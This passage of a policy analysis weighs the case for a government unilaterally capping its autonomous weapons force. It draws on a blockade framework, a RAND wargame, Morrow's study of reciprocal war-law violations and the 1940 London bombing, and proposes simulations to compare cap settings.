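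Announcing the cap might help too. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, compares four versions of a naval blockade by autonomous weapons and judges it most stable when the weapons behave predictably and the other side knows what they will do. This only partly supports declaring a cap, because the blockade in the example is certain to attack anyone who crosses a line. If a cap is declared, the neighbor knows when the force will stop attacking, which may encourage an aggressor.

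The main argument against a cap comes from the RAND game. The side that kept people in charge of decisions escalated less but lost the initiative, and China chose when to escalate. The historical evidence is also discouraging. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare" after finding that violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

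Restraint can also end after one mistake. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and accidentally hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. A rate limit of 4 would have allowed that first raid, and a geofence around London would have failed if it had relied on the same faulty navigation.

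Morrow's finding is weaker evidence against a cap than it first appears. Armies break the laws of war when an enemy does partly because obeying them alone seems to bring no reward, while a government that caps its own force immediately gains some protection against accidents caused by its own software. The case for a one-sided cap is therefore fairly strong when the concern is accidents, but weak when it is a neighbor that wants a war.

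Testers can estimate a cap's benefits and drawbacks by running the same crisis with no caps, with a cap on each side alone, and with caps on both sides. They should run this set once with a neighbor that only responds to attacks and again with one that plans to seize the strait. If capping only the government's side prevents most of the accidental wars with the first neighbor but means losing the strait to the second, the government has to judge which neighbor it faces.
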